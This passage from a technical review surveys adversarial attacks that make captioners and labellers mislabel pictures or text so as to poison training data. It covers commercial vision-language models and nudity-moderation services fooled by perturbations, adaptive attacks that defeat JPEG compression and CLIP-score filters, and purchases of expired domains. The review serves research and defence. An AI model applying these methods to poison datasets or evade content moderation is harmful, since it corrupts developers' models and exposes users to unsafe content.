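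Wu and colleagues put the altered pictures into their own training sets and did not attack any company's training run. They assumed, based on earlier research, that an outsider can get pictures into a collection from the web. In a real attack, the altered pictures would also have to get through the developer's resizing, filtering and removal of duplicates.

### Do perturbations make the poison stronger?

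Wu and colleagues claim that altered pictures poison a generator more strongly than plain wrong captions. On SD2.1, altered pictures did better in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. On SDXL they did better by one point, and on FLUX plain wrong captions did better by one point. The FLUX test left little room for a difference because both success rates were close to 100%. A comparison with 25 pictures per concept would have left more.

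The paper gives a standard deviation of one or two points for each SD2.1 result. Chance variation among 250 generated pictures would produce a deviation of about this size, so these figures probably don't include differences between training runs. The ten-point gap for CogVLM on Photo-Concept-Bucket is too large to come from the choice of pictures alone, but most of the other gaps are small enough that a second training run might change them.

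The group argues that the perturbation makes a picture-caption pair harder for the generator to fit, so training changes the weights more. They found that altered pictures produced a higher loss on the original SD2.1. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, since hand-changed captions may also differ in wording from model-written ones. Using identical captions for altered and unaltered copies of the same pictures would isolate the effect of the perturbation.

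The more important result for a developer is that altered pictures were about as harmful as plain wrong captions. The generators evidently learned from the visible content as well as the faint pattern. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues had left open a more reassuring possibility, that a downstream model would connect the word "cat" with the faint pattern and largely ignore the visible statue.

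### Captioning services from Google and Microsoft

All these attacks used the captioner's weights. Without them, the basic attack failed, because pictures made for one captioner fooled another less than 1% of the time. Wu's group therefore searched for perturbations that lowered the average distance across eight publicly available CLIP image encoders at once. They tested the result on their three open captioners, which they treated as unknown, and on two commercial services:

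| Captioner | Altered pictures mislabelled | Poison success rate on SD2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% | Not reported |
| BLIP-3 | 81% | Not reported |
| CogVLM | 19% | Not reported |
| Microsoft Azure AI | 42% | 82% |
| Google Vertex AI | 45% | 73% |

The attack worked least well on CogVLM, probably because its encoder differs more from the eight that the attack used. LLaVA's encoder belongs to OpenAI's CLIP family, which supplied four of the eight, so its 73% is a weaker test of transfer. The poison success rates of 73% and 82% apply only to selected pictures, because the group sent altered pictures to each service, kept those that got the wrong caption, and fine-tuned SD2.1 on 125 of them per concept. More than half of the altered pictures had not got the wrong caption. The group also used only four pairs of concepts, the same four as in its defence trials, which it had chosen because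 the basic attack worked best on them.

An attacker can make this selection only if the service is open to the public and its model doesn't change before the developer uses it. Checking a picture took about five queries. Existing detectors of suspicious queries are designed for attacks that send thousands per picture, so they would probably miss this one.

Wu and colleagues reported their findings to both companies, and Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact. The tests do show that the captions can harm someone who trains on them, but not that any developer has trained a generator on captions from either service.

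### Defences, and attacks that anticipate them

The defence trials used CogVLM, Photo-Concept-Bucket and SD2.1. The defence that takes the least compute changes a copy of each picture before captioning and then pairs the caption with the original, so the generator still trains on undamaged pictures. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account when it searches for the perturbation. Wu's adaptive attack included an approximation of JPEG compression in this search.

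| Change before captioning | Mislabelled, basic attack | Mislabelled, adaptive attack | Poison success, basic attack | Poison success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Gaussian blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Gaussian noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

JPEG compression stopped the basic attack completely but did little against an adaptive attack designed to survive it. The adaptive attack also worked better than the basic one against blur and noise, although the group had not designed it for them. The noise result shows that poisoning can work with few mislabelled pictures. The poison success rate was 58%, the same as with 25 mislabelled pictures in the earlier test. About 33 pictures per concept were mislabelled this time, if the group again altered 125 for each.

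A developer can also filter the captioned pictures. Each of three filters was set to discard 5% of clean pairs. A filter based on caption quality removed only 1% of the altered pairs. One based on high generator loss removed 45%, which would leave about 69 of 125 altered pictures per concept. One based on how well CLIP scored the match between picture and caption removed every altered pair, because a picture of a statue doesn't match a caption about a cat.

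The adaptive attack cut that to 6% by also searching for changes that raise CLIP's score for the match between the altered picture and the wrong caption. This attacker knows the filter's method and parameters, so the result doesn't show that every filter of this type will fail. The filter removed only 13% of the pictures from the attack on unknown captioners, but that attack used eight CLIP encoders, including all four of OpenAI's. A filter that shares no encoder with the attack would be a better test.

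DiffPure, a stronger defence, adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise along with most of the perturbation. It reduced the rate of mislabelling under the adaptive attack to 1.7%. However, it blurred details that the captioner needed, and the average CLIP score of the captions for clean pictures fell from 0.31 to 0.24. Developers often discard pairs that score below 0.2, which would now remove more than a quarter of the training set. When the group trained a generator on data from this process, a prompt for two small birds on rocks by the sea produced a picture without birds.

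Purifying 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one TITAN RTX graphics card, or about 45 seconds per picture. At that speed, 100 million pictures would take a thousand such cards about 52 days. A large company could afford this, so the loss of caption quality may be the greater obstacle. The purifier was trained on ImageNet and used with its default settings, and one built for large, detailed photographs might lower caption quality less.

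They also tried several captioners at once, following the procedure used for Nvidia's SANA. Three models each wrote a caption, and a rule based on CLIP scores picked one. When the rule always took the highest-scoring caption, 99% of the altered pictures were mislabelled and the poison success rate was 84%. The adaptive attack had raised the score of the wrong caption, so the rule usually selected it. When the choice was as random as the procedure allows, mislabelling fell to 38% and the poison success rate to 60%.

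The 38% is close to one third, which is what a random choice would give if the attack had fooled only one of the three captioners. In that case, discarding pictures whose captions disagree would have stopped most of the attack, but neither version of the rule discarded them. The attack on eight encoders would be harder to stop this way because the same method can fool both LLaVA and BLIP-3. *VALD* (2026) instead tries to detect altered pictures, including those made with the method that Wu's group adopted.

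In all the adaptive trials, the attacker knew the defence in advance. On the web, the attacker often posts a picture once, and the developer can choose a defence later. This is a problem for Hemlock, a tool that Wu's group plans to release so that artists can use these perturbations to deter training on their work without consent. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* tested earlier tools that alter artworks to prevent generators from copying an artist's style, and found that simple steps such as enlarging the picture with standard software defeated them. Those tools did not attack captioners, but Hemlock's pictures would also have to withstand steps that its designers had not foreseen.

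### Later work with model-written captions and labels

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) applies the same idea to malware. Its attackers alter files so that antivirus software mislabels them, and developers may then use those labels to train their own detectors.

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related weakness in systems that look up pictures to answer questions. In one of its two set-ups, a model captions every picture in a collection, the system finds the picture whose caption best fits the question, and another model answers from the picture itself. The attacker edits a detail that the captioner is unlikely to mention, such as the number of toes on a rooster. The caption stays harmless, but the answering model uses that detail when someone asks how many toes a rooster has.

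With collections of 30,000 entries, the attack made the whole system produce the chosen wrong answer in 40% to 65% of cases. It did not require access to any of the models. These rates exclude the 27% of questions for which the editing procedure produced no usable picture. The same model, Gemma 4-31B, chose the wrong answers, approved the edited pictures and judged whether the attack had worked, so its errors could affect all three steps. The collections also consisted of general photographs. The edited picture would face more competition in a collection with several correct pictures of roosters.

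The attack shows a limit of checking captions, since a caption can fit a picture well and still leave out the detail that someone has changed. These edits are not adversarial examples, because a person who counted the toes would also get the wrong number, and the attack doesn't affect training.

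## Evidence from labelling systems in use

Wu's group misled captioning services from Google and Microsoft without access to their weights, but the group trained the poisoned generators itself. Researchers have misled commercial classifiers without such access since at least 2016. Evidence that anyone has done this to corrupt training data is much harder to find.

### Copying a classifier through its answers

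Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a digit classifier on MetaMind, an online service that trained models for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and MetaMind trained a network on them without revealing its design. The network was about 95% accurate and returned a label for each picture but no probabilities.

The researchers then built a substitute for MetaMind's model. In one version they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, asked MetaMind to label them and trained a small network on the labels. They then made a variant of each digit by moving its pixels along the signs of the substitute's gradient, and had MetaMind label the variants too. Each round of this doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 pictures after six rounds. The substitute's output changes quickly in the directions of these variants, so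 MetaMind's labels for them were especially informative about its decision boundaries.

This substitute recognised only 67% of ordinary test digits, but MetaMind's network misclassified 78.7% of the adversarial examples the group made for it with FGSM. When the group began training the substitute with 150 MNIST test digits instead, the figure was 84.2%. An attacker therefore needs neither the original training data nor an accurate copy of the network. However, the perturbations were large, with an epsilon of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels.

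The errors were also concentrated. At an epsilon of 0.25, MetaMind labelled 89% of the altered threes as eights, although the attack did not target any particular label. Such an attack on a labelling pipeline could give most pictures of one kind the same wrong label.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that models on Amazon's and Google's platforms misclassified 96.2% and 88.9% of the researchers' adversarial examples, and that the attacker needed labels for only 800 inputs. But the researchers had created these models on their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service learned from each customer's data, unlike Cloud Vision, the ready-made labeller that the 2018 paper attacked. The 2016 error rates show that an attacker can copy a hidden model well enough to fool it, but not how easily a large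 commercial labeller makes mistakes.

### Open captioners

An attacker doesn't need a substitute model if the developer labels pictures with one that anyone can download. Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, used the weights of BLIP, an open captioner from Salesforce, to find patterns that can be added to any picture to make BLIP include a chosen word in its caption. BLIP divides a picture into small squares, and each pattern changes seven of them, about 1.2% of the area. Parekh built the patterns from 20 photographs and tested them on 50 from a different collection. On average, 94% to 96% of the captions contained the chosen word, depending on whether it was an ordinary word, an insult or slang. With only three altered squares, the averages were 46% to 61%.

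An attacker with a pattern that works on every picture doesn't have to search for a new one each time. But the same squares then recur throughout the poisoned pictures, which gives the developer something to look for. Parekh states no limit (epsilon) on how much the pixels inside the squares can change, and the method that CaptionFool adapts sets none, so a reviewer might well notice the noise. Parekh tested the attack on only one captioner, which dates from 2022.

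In August 2026, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* tested four more recent open models with perturbations spread over the whole picture. Its attack used the weights of each model's image encoder and an epsilon of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. The researchers paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target photographs, and a small language model judged the resulting descriptions. The attack succeeded if the description matched the target photograph, for targeted attacks, or no longer matched the original, for untargeted ones.

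| Model | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 94% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2% | 93% |

Making a description wrong was much easier than replacing it with one the attacker chose. The targeted results matter more to someone who wants to corrupt training data, because scattered errors do less harm.

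The 2% rate for Phi-3.5-Vision doesn't establish that the model is safe. Raising epsilon to 0.2, about 51 grey levels, didn't increase the rate, so the size of the perturbation probably wasn't limiting the attack. The search took only 50 steps, and a longer or better one might have found more adversarial examples.

### Commercial vision-language models

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) deliberately used an old attack, PGD, to find out how little an attacker needs. They ran it against several public CLIP encoders, usually limiting the change to each pixel to 8 grey levels, and gave the resulting images to commercial models whose weights they did not use.

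In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events so that the encoders associated them with the words "fake news". They then asked each model five times whether the event was real. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the answers.

| Model | Answers that called the event fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% |
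| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

Zhang and colleagues write that every model except Claude was wrong most of the time, but Qwen's error rate is slightly under half. Each percentage comes from 40 answers about eight pictures, so small differences between models mean little.

The group also altered photographs of ten public figures so that models would misidentify each person as each of the other nine, which made 90 pictures. Four models gave the intended wrong name for 22% to 54% of the pictures and failed to give the correct name for 84% to 96%. The group left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because both refuse to name people in photographs.

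In the test closest to ordinary labelling, researchers used two commercial services that detect nudity. Both had flagged ten explicit pictures with an average confidence above 98%. The researchers made 100 altered versions of these pictures, and neither service flagged any of them. The services labelled the altered pictures "neutral" with average confidences of 91.8% and 90.7%, so a filter that accepted labels with confidence above 90% would probably have kept many of them.

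Pictures with prominent writing were harder to alter, probably because the models can recognise text. For a medicine box, the group raised the limit to 32 grey levels. The group chose its source and target pictures by hand, so these rates may not hold for pictures picked at random.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, ran a larger test with 1,000 randomly chosen target photographs and ten commercial models. Their attack used only three public CLIP models. Earlier attacks matched the final output of such encoders. This one matched several late layers and randomly switched off parts of the encoders during the search. Both changes were meant to keep the perturbation from depending on quirks of the three CLIP models.

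To measure success, they had the attacked model caption both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model scored how similar the captions were. A score above 0.5 counted as a success. The average success rate over the ten models was 77.1% at a limit of 16 grey levels. Six of the models also faced smaller perturbations:

| Model | 16 grey levels | 12 grey levels | 8 grey levels |
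|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 77.2% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude 4.6 | 81.6% | 63% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 80.9% | 67% | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85.7% | 72% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 83.2% | 71% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.7% | 67% | 25% |

The rates in the last two columns are all whole numbers, which suggests samples of about 100 pictures. The 0.5 threshold is also fairly lenient. The average similarity over the ten models was 0.65, and a caption can pass while still mentioning something from the original picture. Wu's group used a stricter test for captions, so the group's lower success rates on commercial services are not comparable with these.

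The choice of attack affected the results as much as the choice of model. On GPT 5.4, a 2025 attack called M-Attack succeeded 29.1% of the time with the same three CLIP models and the same limit of 16 grey levels. A developer who tested a labeller only against M-Attack would have greatly underestimated the risk.

### Are newer models harder to fool?

Nie and colleagues also attacked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 64% to 70% when the model could reason at length before answering. In a moderation test, the models had to label pictures yes or no for a given kind of unsafe content, so the result doesn't depend on how a judge scores captions. The attack lowered GPT-5.5's average detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1%, and that of Claude Opus 4.8 from 65.7% to 1.0%.

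Newer models resisted attack better than older ones in some comparisons and worse in others. In *DarkLLM* (2026), M-Attack's success rate fell from 65% of pictures on GPT-4o to 34% on GPT-5-mini, and from 53% on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 42% on Gemini 3 Flash. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models on a different task, deciding whether a picture and a text match. But *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a success rate of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7.

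A newer model may resist an old attack only because it differs more from the encoders the attack used, in which case the protection will last until someone designs an attack that transfers better.

Altered pictures can fool models on ordinary chat websites as well as through developers' programming interfaces. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows answers from the chat websites of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 and a GPT-5 model. All three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as a scene with elephants. The perturbations evidently survived whatever processing the websites applied, but these isolated examples don't show how often the attack works.

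### Rewritten text

Text has no pixels to shift by a grey level, so an attacker has to change words and keep the meaning. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, did this with language models that rewrote a text over as many as eight rounds, using the target model's label as feedback. They started only from texts that the target had labelled correctly. An attack succeeded if the label became wrong and another model still judged the new text similar enough to the old one. The table gives the results of their more elaborate method:

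| Texts | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam by text message | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 61.3% |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| False news statements | 65.5% | 100% |

An earlier method that used typos, synonyms and simple paraphrases succeeded at most 1.2% of the time. The new method cost about seven cents per text on GPT-4o, so an attacker could try a thousand texts for about $70.

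It is hard to tell whether the labels were wrong. When Sultana and colleagues read some of the rewritten texts, the hateful posts seemed less aggressive and the spam had often lost its links and phone numbers. Some false news had turned into openly fictional scenarios. If a rewritten post is no longer hateful, "not hateful" is the correct label and the text is not an adversarial example.

This also affects how to read the transfer results, in which the successful GPT-4o rewrites fooled other classifiers between 68% and 100% of the time. The classifiers may share a weakness, or the rewriting may have removed what made the texts hateful or toxic. Human readers could settle this by labelling the rewritten texts without seeing the originals. Until then, the success rates are upper limits on how often rewriting fools a classifier while the text stays hateful or toxic.

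### Wrong results without an attacker

Machine labels can lead to false conclusions even if nobody alters the texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social-science studies, using 18 language models and many prompts. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than another's. They call it "hacking" when a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings produces a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not.

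With the most capable models tested, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, and with small models half were. The most common error was missing a real difference, and errors were most frequent where a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. A few wrong labels can reverse a result if it is close, but thousands may not change it if it is clear. Because the 31% is a share of conclusions, not of labels, it can't be compared with the attack rates reported by Sultana and colleagues.

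By choosing among the tested models and prompts, a dishonest researcher could also easily have produced a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no real effect, and hidden 98.1% of the real effects. Baumann and colleagues report that nobody could reliably tell such an analysis from an honest one afterwards. A surprising result from machine-labelled text is therefore poor evidence of an outside attack.

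### Buying a place in the data

To corrupt a training set, an attacker must also get altered items into it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that this could be cheap. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, so each developer downloads their own copy of the pictures. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the addresses on the list.

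For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought domains that hosted at least 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000. Researchers bought some of these domains and recorded the requests they received. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads of ten image collections, but they served no pictures.

To estimate the damage, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the data, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a CLIP model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of trials. This attacker couldn't edit captions, so had to look for expired domains whose pictures already had suitable captions.

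Recaptioning would remove this limit, because an attacker who can fool the captioner also controls the caption. Wu's experiments tested the captions, and Carlini and colleagues tested access to the collection, but neither group combined the two tests.

Wu's group used 125 altered pictures per concept in a fine-tuning set of 12,500. If an attacker controlled 0.01% of a large collection and a developer drew 12,500 pictures from it at random, only about one would be the attacker's. The attacker would need to know which pictures the developer prefers, or aim at a concept that few other pictures show.

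### The search for a real case

There are no known, confirmed cases of adversarial examples corrupting a labelling pipeline in use. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because hardly anyone has looked for such cases.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains for poisoning by searching two collections for domains that had changed both their owner and their pictures. They found one such domain in CC3M, the smaller collection, and it served advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. About 175 million of LAION's pictures had changed since its release, but the reasons appeared harmless in the few thousand domains they sampled.

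Their search would not have found altered pictures that someone posted on an ordinary website before the collection was made, because the pictures would not have changed afterwards and the domain would still have its original owner.

People have tried to poison image generators. The Nightshade team released its tool in January 2024 and reported 250,000 downloads within five days. But the downloads don't show that anyone posted an altered picture, that a developer collected one or that it damaged a generator. Nightshade also relies on correct captions, so even a proven success would not be a case of adversarial mislabelling.

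The closest recorded incident involves malware. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reports that in 2020 someone used a code-rewriting tool to make many variants of one ransomware file and uploaded them to VirusTotal, where antivirus products scan files. Several products labelled the variants as that ransomware, although most of the variants no longer worked. According to the catalogue, the uploads contaminated data used to train detectors. The incident shows that outsiders can put misleading items into a machine-labelled collection. But the tool rewrote code without searching for a model's mistakes, so the variants were not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

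NIST's 2025 taxonomy is useful for describing such incidents, but it doesn't count how many have happened.

### Would a real attacker bother?

Gilmer and colleagues (2018) and Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers often have simpler methods than computing a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues accept much of this criticism of earlier research, noting that a sticker or an unusual input can often have the same effect without being invisible.

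Labelling pipelines are also open to simple attacks that don't require computing a gradient. An attacker could collect ordinary photographs that the labeller already gets wrong and post many copies with small variations. Someone who takes over an expired domain can replace a picture hosted there. An insider can choose a model or prompt that gives the desired labels.

Zhang and colleagues reply that invisible changes matter when a person and a model look at the same picture, because the person has no reason to doubt the model's answer. This argument is strong for fact-checking on social media but weaker for training data, where people rarely look at the pictures, so a visible change might work as well as an invisible one.

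With a targeted perturbation, an attacker can attach a chosen label to a chosen subject instead of relying on mistakes the labeller happens to make. Perturbations can also work where the simpler method of posting a false description fails because a captioner rewrites every caption.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because an attack on unaudited labels would probably go unnoticed. If developers discovered and reported one in twenty such attacks, the chance that ten separate attacks would all remain unknown would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If audits exposed half of all attacks, that chance would be about 0.1%, and the lack of known cases would be good evidence that attacks are rare.

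## Hardening the labeller and the labelling process: results of trials

Planted pictures would probably go unnoticed, so developers have reason to make their labellers harder to fool without waiting for proof of an attack. The defence with the longest record is adversarial training, in which the developer makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly.

### Training on one-step examples

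Szegedy's group had mixed adversarial examples into its training data, but the L-BFGS search was too slow for large experiments. FGSM made the idea practical. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the mixed loss

$$\alpha\, J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the original picture and its altered copy counted equally. They made new altered copies at every step, using the network's current weights.

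In a linear two-class model with score $s(x)$, the loss on the altered copy has an exact form:

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\epsilon \textstyle\sum_i |w_i| - y\,s(x)\big)\Big)$$

Training can lower this loss by shrinking the weights or by moving the score further to the correct side. Once the score exceeds the penalty by a wide margin, the loss is close to zero and the penalty stops shrinking the weights, whereas ordinary weight decay continues to shrink them. (The formula printed in the paper gives the penalty the wrong sign for one of the two classes.)

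On MNIST, FGSM at an epsilon of 0.25 caused 89.4% error in a maxout network before adversarial training and 17.9% after it. Error on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to an average of 0.78%, although the adversarially trained network was larger. Its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, so a confidence filter would be of limited help.

Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, because such noise rarely produces a difficult picture. The error rate under FGSM was 86.2% when the noise moved each pixel up or down by epsilon at random, and 90.4% when it was drawn evenly from the whole permitted range.

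The 17.9% was measured against the same one-step attack that the network trained on. The mixed loss includes only one altered copy of each picture, so a network can lower it through gradient masking, as Inception v3 did, and still fail against stronger attacks. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) describes a sudden form of this failure, "catastrophic overfitting", in which resistance to strong attacks drops to almost nothing during training while accuracy on clean images stays high.

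### Training on the worst change found

Mądry and colleagues put the search for the most damaging perturbation inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x + r,\, y)\Big]$$

For each batch of pictures, the developer holds the weights fixed and runs PGD to approximate the inner maximum, then holds the altered pictures fixed and takes one ordinary training step to lower the loss on them. If PGD has found the true worst case, that step also lowers the worst-case loss, because the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the pictures that maximise it. If PGD does not reach the worst case, the network trains on examples that are too easy.

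Recent work on CIFAR-10 usually runs ten PGD steps of 2 grey levels each, within a limit of 8. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that each training step then takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Pan and Yao compared cheaper methods using the same network, a ResNet-18, and the same training schedule on CIFAR-10. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the tester no settings to choose:

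| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| NuAT (one step, with a penalty on inconsistent outputs) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

One-step training can therefore come close to PGD if something keeps the loss from curving, but it remains less dependable. Another one-step method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. If two of the runs had the same score, the third scored about 3%. By the same calculation, that run scored about 37% under 50 steps of PGD, so a developer who tested only with PGD might have accepted a network with almost no robustness.

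### Where the benchmarks stand

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on it with ordinary ones, and noted that the newest entry dates from 2024. The top-ranked models use a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) offers a more recent comparison.

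| Data set and epsilon | Best ordinary model, clean images | RobustBench leader, clean images | RobustBench leader, AutoAttack | 2026 model, clean images | 2026 model, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 grey levels | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 70.0% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet, 4 grey levels | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 76.3% | 56.4% |

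The 2026 models are no more accurate under attack than the leading models. Huang's group trained its classifiers to match the internal representations of an image generator, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 to 2.1 points compared with the same networks trained without that step.

AutoAttack changed the label of about a fifth of the ImageNet pictures that the leading model had classified correctly. An attacker who has the labeller's weights can test pictures before posting them and discard the failures, so fewer than four fifths of the posted pictures would fail. At AutoAttack's success rate, the attacker would have to prepare about five pictures for each one that works, or more to get a particular wrong label, but this extra work is hardly prohibitive.

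The attacker also doesn't have to keep to the benchmark's limit on how much each value can change. The 2026 model for CIFAR-10 scored 91.7% when the limit was 2 grey levels and 72.0% when it was 8, and many of the attacks on captioners used 16. Robustness to one kind of change also doesn't guarantee robustness to another. One of Huang's ImageNet models scored 56.4% when every value could change by up to 4 grey levels, but only 47.6% when the limit was a Euclidean length of 2. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 4 grey levels has a Euclidean length of about 6.1, so the second limit allows less change overall, but it allows larger changes to fewer pixels.

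Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared the ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design and found an average loss of 8.5 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because he took the ordinary models' accuracies from published sources with different training recipes. In a collection of a million pictures, a loss of that size would add 85,000 wrong labels, while the attacker in the invented ambulance example planted 800. The extra errors would be scattered, so each would do less harm, but a developer who expects few attacks could easily lose more than they gain.

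### Can more computing solve it?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 to see how robustness grows with network size and the amount of data. Their best network scored 73.7% under AutoAttack. Training it took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, or about four weeks on one H100 processor at the full speed assumed in the paper. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100s.

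Part of the limit may come from the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best network and judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Those pictures don't meet the definition of an adversarial example, and without them the network's score rises to 79.5%. Three colleagues are a small panel, and CIFAR-10 pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so the share of invalid pictures could be quite different for larger photographs. But the result shows that keeping changes within 8 grey levels doesn't guarantee that people will still read a picture correctly.

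Amini and colleagues raised the same network's score from 73.7% to 75.3% without retraining it. Their method calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each internal channel over the training set, and then flattens small variations around the mean:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

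Here $\alpha$ sets the width of the flat range. If a channel has a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and an $\alpha$ of 0.2, a value of 2.15 becomes 2, while 2.5 stays unchanged. The idea is that common, small variations carry little information about the object, but an attacker can exploit them.

For captioners, the developer can harden just the image encoder, the part that Wu's group attacked. An approach called FARE fine-tunes the encoder, without labels, to represent an altered picture in nearly the same way as the original. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) applied it to a vision-language model with 20 billion parameters on a single machine with four H100 processors. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that training a small robust CLIP encoder took about 10 hours on one A100 processor, and a larger one took about six days on four. A company that captions millions of pictures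 could afford that, and the accuracy it would lose on ordinary pictures is likely to matter more than the cost of training.

### When the attacker knows the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, the tester knows how the defence works and designs an attack against it. JPEG compression failed this test in the trials by Wu's group.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Individual papers have reported breaking eight, nine, ten or thirteen defences, which suggests that the defences shared a few mistakes.

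Overlooking gradient masking is a common mistake. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found an unintended case. Some classifiers trained to read voting ballots were so confident that the computer rounded their probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. The calculated gradient was then zero, so the attack had no direction to follow. Changing the attack's loss function solved the problem. Numerical precision can matter in other ways too. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* found that attacks were much stronger with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

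Testers have standard ways around gradient masking. If the defence contains a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding, they use the real step in the forward pass and the gradient of a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the defence adds random changes, they average the gradient over many random draws. They can also make the adversarial examples on another model, or use an attack that needs no gradients.

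A defence can survive these tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and reconstruct a picture before classification to try to remove the perturbation. One seemed strong only because of gradient masking, and it failed against adaptive attacks. Two others, built to reconstruct realistic-looking pictures, lost only a little accuracy. Attacks that used their true gradients were the most effective or nearly so, which is evidence against masking. But with perturbations of 16 grey levels, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than the true one, so the results may somewhat overstate these defences' strength against large perturbations.

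MeanSparse needs the same care, because no gradient passes through the range it flattens. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, which gives some protection against a false result, but a score from a fixed set of attacks is still an upper bound on robustness.

Adaptive attacks have so far taken expert work. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could carry them out instead, and in early 2025 their best agent succeeded against 21% of real defences. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is probably out of date. A defence may work better than adaptive tests suggest if its developer keeps it secret, but an attacker can easily guess common steps such as JPEG compression.

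### What a certificate guarantees

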